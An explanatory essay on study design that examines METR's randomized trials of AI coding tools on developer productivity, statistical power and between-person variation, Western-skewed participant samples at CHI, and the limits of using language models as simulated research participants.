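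### The trial

The participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. Each task took about two hours, and the developers were paid $150 an hour. With AI allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best in early 2025 and are now long out of date.

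The team listed the tasks before the coin toss, so they had a fixed amount of work to time. Some earlier studies instead counted lines of code or completed changes, which AI can increase even when developers don't get more done. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code, but the amount of software they released did not rise as much.

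Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Among outside experts, 34 economists predicted an average saving of 39%, and 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had shortened their tasks by 20%.

The developers reported their own working times, so Becker and colleagues compared these with screen recordings. On the tasks that had both, the slowdown was 24% by the reported times and 25% by the recordings. Small validation studies like this were nearly absent from the SPHERE review. The comparison also shows that people can report their working times reliably and still badly misjudge how AI affects them. The developers knew roughly how long a task had taken, but nobody does the same task both with and without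 AI, so they had to guess how long it would have taken the other way.

### What the trial could detect

The analysis estimates the effect of AI from this regression:

log(actual time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and the percentage change in time is exp(b) − 1. The forecast matters because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. Without the forecast, the slowdown would be 34%.

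The published interval implies that b is about 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.08. By the usual rule of 2.8 standard errors, the trial had 80% power to detect a saving of about 20% or a slowdown of about 25%. It would almost certainly have detected the savings the experts predicted, and it had about 93% power to detect the 24% saving the developers predicted. It had only about 23% power to detect a true slowdown of 10%. An estimated slowdown had to reach about 17% to be statistically significant, so the observed 19% may well exaggerate the true effect.

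The evidence for a gap between expectation and result is much stronger, because the whole interval is far from every forecast. In an account of how it presented the trial, METR (2025) said it had considered putting this gap in the headline. It thought the gap was better supported and more likely to hold in other settings. It led with the slowdown anyway, because that was a real measured effect and playing it down would have misled readers if METR's own view of AI was too optimistic.

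### Why more tasks cannot replace more people

The interval comes from a standard calculation that treats the 246 tasks as separate observations, and it applies to these 16 developers. Becker and colleagues defend the calculation by pointing out that they did not draw the developers at random. They recruited through professional networks, online communities and GitHub. They selected about 20 of the 51 people who filled in a first survey, and several of those dropped out.

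A claim about experienced open-source developers in general has a further source of error, since AI may help some of them more than others. If the true effect varies between developers with a standard deviation of τ, and J developers do equal numbers of tasks, then:

(standard error)² = τ²/J + (error from tasks)²

More tasks reduce only the second term. Suppose τ is 20 percentage points. With an average slowdown of 19%, about two-thirds of developers would then fall between 1% faster and 39% slower. With 16 developers, the first term alone gives a standard error of 20/√16, or 5 points, however many tasks each developer does. That is a margin of error of about 10 points, even if the 16 are a random sample.

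The table shows the standard error for different designs. It assumes that task-to-task variation contributes 9 points with 15 tasks per developer, which is close to what the published interval implies.

| Developers | Tasks each | Standard error for these developers | Standard error for the wider population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 9.0 points | 10.3 points |
| 16 | 60 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| 16 | 600 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
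| 64 | 15 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The second and fourth rows both have 960 tasks. Spreading them over 64 people gives a better estimate for the population than having 16 people do four times as many each, and is about as good as having 16 people do 9,600 in total. In the first row, which resembles the actual trial, tasks are still the larger source of error, so more tasks would have helped METR at first. Later, the number of developers would have limited the precision of the estimate.

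When Becker and colleagues recalculated the interval by resampling developers as well as tasks, it became somewhat wider, as expected from the first row. The original interval starts at only 2%, so a small widening is enough to make the direction of the effect uncertain for developers outside the trial.

Nobody knows τ for this population, and the trial is too small to estimate it well. AI appeared to slow down 12 of the 16 developers and speed up the other four, but these individual estimates are very noisy because each developer did only about 15 tasks. If AI had slowed every developer by exactly 19%, four or five would still have appeared faster with AI by chance. The split is therefore compatible with both no variation between developers and a great deal of it.

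### What the result does not show

Becker and colleagues list six claims that their evidence does not support. Four concern other people or other tools: that AI fails to speed up most software developers, that it fails to speed up people in other fields, that developers with much more practice would gain nothing, and that later systems would still slow down the same people on the same projects. The other two are that nobody could use the existing tools more effectively, and that these developers gained on none of their tasks.

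The study's own data are a reason to expect different results elsewhere. AI slowed the developers more on the kinds of tasks they already knew well, although the evidence for this is only moderate. If this pattern holds, AI would help more with a small new project or with code the developer has never seen.

The trial included no beginners or average programmers, so it is not evidence about them, but some readers generalised from it anyway. In the discussion of *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a post by a participant, one commenter argued that the result "generalizes pretty well" and that AI slows down nearly everyone except the most incompetent programmers on the most standard tasks. That may have been a reasonable guess in 2025.

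### Groups that a small sample misses

A random sample of 16 people will often include nobody from a minority. If 10% of a population has some trait, the chance that none of the 16 participants has it is 0.9^16, or 19%. With 12 participants, the most common number at CHI, it is 28%. For a trait that 5% of people have, the chance is 44% with 16 participants and 54% with 12. A study needs 29 participants to be 95% sure of including at least one person from a group that makes up 10% of the population. The five-user rule applies the same formula to usability problems.

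One participant from a minority group is also far too few to measure the effect on that group. If the group makes up 10% of the population, a random sample of 16 has a less than 2% chance of including five or more of its members.

In the METR trial, Becker and colleagues grouped tasks by the developer's hours of experience with Cursor to see whether practice helps. They found little difference up to 50 hours. Beyond 50 hours, AI reduced task time by about 25%, but all those tasks came from one developer. After publication, a second developer told the team that he had misreported his experience and had more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and adding his tasks to the experienced group changed its estimated time saving from 25% to roughly zero. Becker and colleagues had warned that the analysis lacked the statistical power for strong conclusions.

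### When developers would not work without AI

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. If τ is 20 points, a random sample of 57 developers would lower the minimum standard error to 2.6 points, from 5 points with 16 developers.

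| | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point towards a time saving, but neither differs significantly from zero. METR (2026) considers them unreliable because of who took part and which tasks the participants submitted.

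More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. The pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

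If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the study underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose AI saves 40% on half of a developer's tasks and nothing on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving is 20%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the average saving on the rest is 13%. The coin toss doesn't prevent this, because it only makes the comparison fair among the tasks that developers submit.

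METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit. The absence of some people and tasks likely did lower the estimates, but the experiment also had a measurement problem whose effect on them is less clear. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to report how long a task had taken. The first trial checked self-reported times against screen recordings, but that check doesn't establish that self-reports are accurate under these new working habits.

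The first trial may have had a milder version of the same bias. Becker and colleagues had suggested that heavy AI users might be less willing to join. They found no sign of this in recruitment conversations, though one participant later said he was unlikely to join another such study for that reason. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, and those who do will be less typical.

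METR's possible remedies all have drawbacks. Higher pay and shorter sessions might persuade more people to comply. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would remove the reason to hold back individual tasks, but it would make the refusals worse and reduce statistical power, since developers would no longer serve as their own comparison.

Another option is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. The team randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. This design prevents participants from choosing their tasks,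 but it samples only one task. Recruiting more people would give a better estimate of Fable 5's advantage on this script, but it wouldn't show whether that advantage extends to other work.

### Mostly Western participants

Selection in HCI usually starts earlier, with where researchers live. In *How WEIRD is CHI?*, Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021) examined every CHI paper from 2016 to 2020 to see whether participants came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") countries. Of 3,269 papers, 2,768 reported a study with people. Only 1,076 of these named the participants' country or gave enough information to infer it, and those 1,076 papers contained 1,507 samples.

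Western countries supplied 73% of the samples but have less than 12% of the world's population. No sample came from 102 of the world's 195 countries. To compare countries, Linxen and colleagues divided each one's share of samples by its share of the world's population, so that a value of 1 means proportionate representation. The United States scores 7.7, China 0.23 and India 0.21. (The paper also says that 46% of samples came from the United States, but this divides the 493 American samples by the number of papers. Their share of all samples is 33%.)

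The true Western share is probably higher than 73%. Authors rarely named the country when readers could assume it was the United States, so many of the papers that don't name one likely had American participants.

The share of non-Western samples rose from 16% in 2016 to 30% in 2020, but it had already reached 29% in 2017. Linxen and colleagues suggest that possible causes include more online studies and the location of the conference. In 81% of the papers, participants came from a country where at least one author worked, so the mix of participants will probably change only as the mix of authors does.

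Psychology was worse on the same measure. A 2008 analysis that Linxen and colleagues cite found that 96% of participants in studies published in leading American psychology journals came from Western countries.

A skewed sample produces a wrong average only if the effect differs between the people in it and the people left out, as it did when students stood in for nurses. Researchers who recruit in one country can't tell whether the effect differs elsewhere. Linxen and colleagues cite findings that a person's culture can affect how much they trust certain website designs, so it would be rash to assume that effects are always the same across countries.

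The split between Western and other countries is crude. Ghai argues in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy* that the world's people do not fall neatly into these two groups. Linxen and colleagues acknowledge that the framework ignores differences within countries. A study of software engineers in Nairobi and Seattle would look balanced on their map, but the participants might have more in common with each other than with most of their neighbours.

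### The "representative sample" as an ideal

Sarkar, a Microsoft researcher, had tried to recruit more widely and came to doubt the goal of a representative sample. *Diversity in Study Participants and a Critique of the “Representative Sample”* (Sarkar, 2024) describes four studies of spreadsheet and data-analysis tools with 15 to 24 participants each. In each study, between 21% and 53% of participants lived in non-WEIRD countries, including Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Japan.

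Recruiting participants from outside WEIRD countries was expensive. In one study the team held 17 sessions with them and could use the data from only five. Some participants had unreliable internet connections or lost electricity during the session. Many of those in Africa joined by phone or tablet, on which the prototype did not work properly, and some had no computer other than a phone. Researchers usually discard an incomplete session and recruit a replacement, which Sarkar recognises as a form of exclusion. This also resembles METR's selection problem, because the people who complete such a study are those with a laptop and a steady power supply. The final sample is therefore less varied than the one the researchers recruited.

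Sarkar's main argument is that representativeness is the wrong ideal for studies of about 20 people, because it leads to a paradox. Researchers seek diversity because they think one group's experience may not match another's. But if they treat one or two Kenyans as representing Kenya, they assume that Kenyans are all alike, which is the kind of assumption they sought diversity to avoid.

Part of Sarkar's argument is wrong, namely the claim that the word "sample" implies a homogeneous population. Statisticians developed random sampling because populations vary. The τ in the earlier formula measures how much people differ, and if they were all alike, one participant would be enough. A random sample of 1,000 Kenyans could represent Kenya quite well on average without implying that any single participant does.

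The conclusion still holds for small studies because two participants give almost no information about a country's average, and researchers rarely choose them at random. Adding two Kenyans to a sample of 20 does not make its average a good estimate for Kenya or for the world.

A small, varied sample can still reveal something that a uniform one would miss. Sarkar's team had assumed that everyone would join from a laptop, and learned from a handful of participants that this was wrong. Sarkar also cites the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear to differ in length because of the arrowheads at their ends. Psychologists thought it was universal until they found that its strength varies between cultures. One clear exception can refute a claim about everyone, but it can't show how common such exceptions are. To find such exceptions, researchers should choose participants who differ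 as much as possible, whether or not their proportions match the population's.

Sarkar considers several other ways to justify small studies, including presenting participants as individuals who represent only themselves, and describing a setting in enough detail for readers to judge whether the findings apply to their own. Sarkar finds none of them fully satisfactory. Funders and companies want general conclusions, and describing a setting in that much detail takes longer than most research projects allow. More detail would still improve on current practice at CHI, where most papers do not even name the participants' country.

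### Language models in place of participants

Since people are expensive and hard to recruit, some researchers ask a language model to answer as participants would. The model has to reproduce what people think or do, including how they differ from one another, which is a different task from judging output.

Researchers can make a simulated sample as large as they like, so its margin of error can be misleadingly small. Asking one model to play 1,000 developers gives a precise estimate of how that model portrays developers, but it doesn't correct any error in the portrayal, just as having a biased rater score more items doesn't remove the bias. If the simulated developers also vary less than real ones, the margin of error will understate even random sampling error. With a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 20, it would be half as large as it should be.

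METR's first trial shows how such a simulation might go wrong. The 88 outside experts were given a detailed description of the study, yet their average forecasts missed the measured result by nearly 60 percentage points. A model trained on what such experts write could easily have made the same prediction, and repeating the simulation a thousand times would have made that prediction look certain. The trial would no longer be a fair test of a current model, whose training data may include the result. To validate a simulation convincingly, researchers need to collect new data from people after the model is trained and compare it with the model's answers for each group of interest, because a model can match the overall average and still be wrong about a minority.

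That requirement limits the savings where researchers would most want them. Simulated participants are most tempting as substitutes for people researchers seldom reach, such as those in the 102 countries without a single sample at CHI, but researchers also have the least data on these people to check the simulation against.
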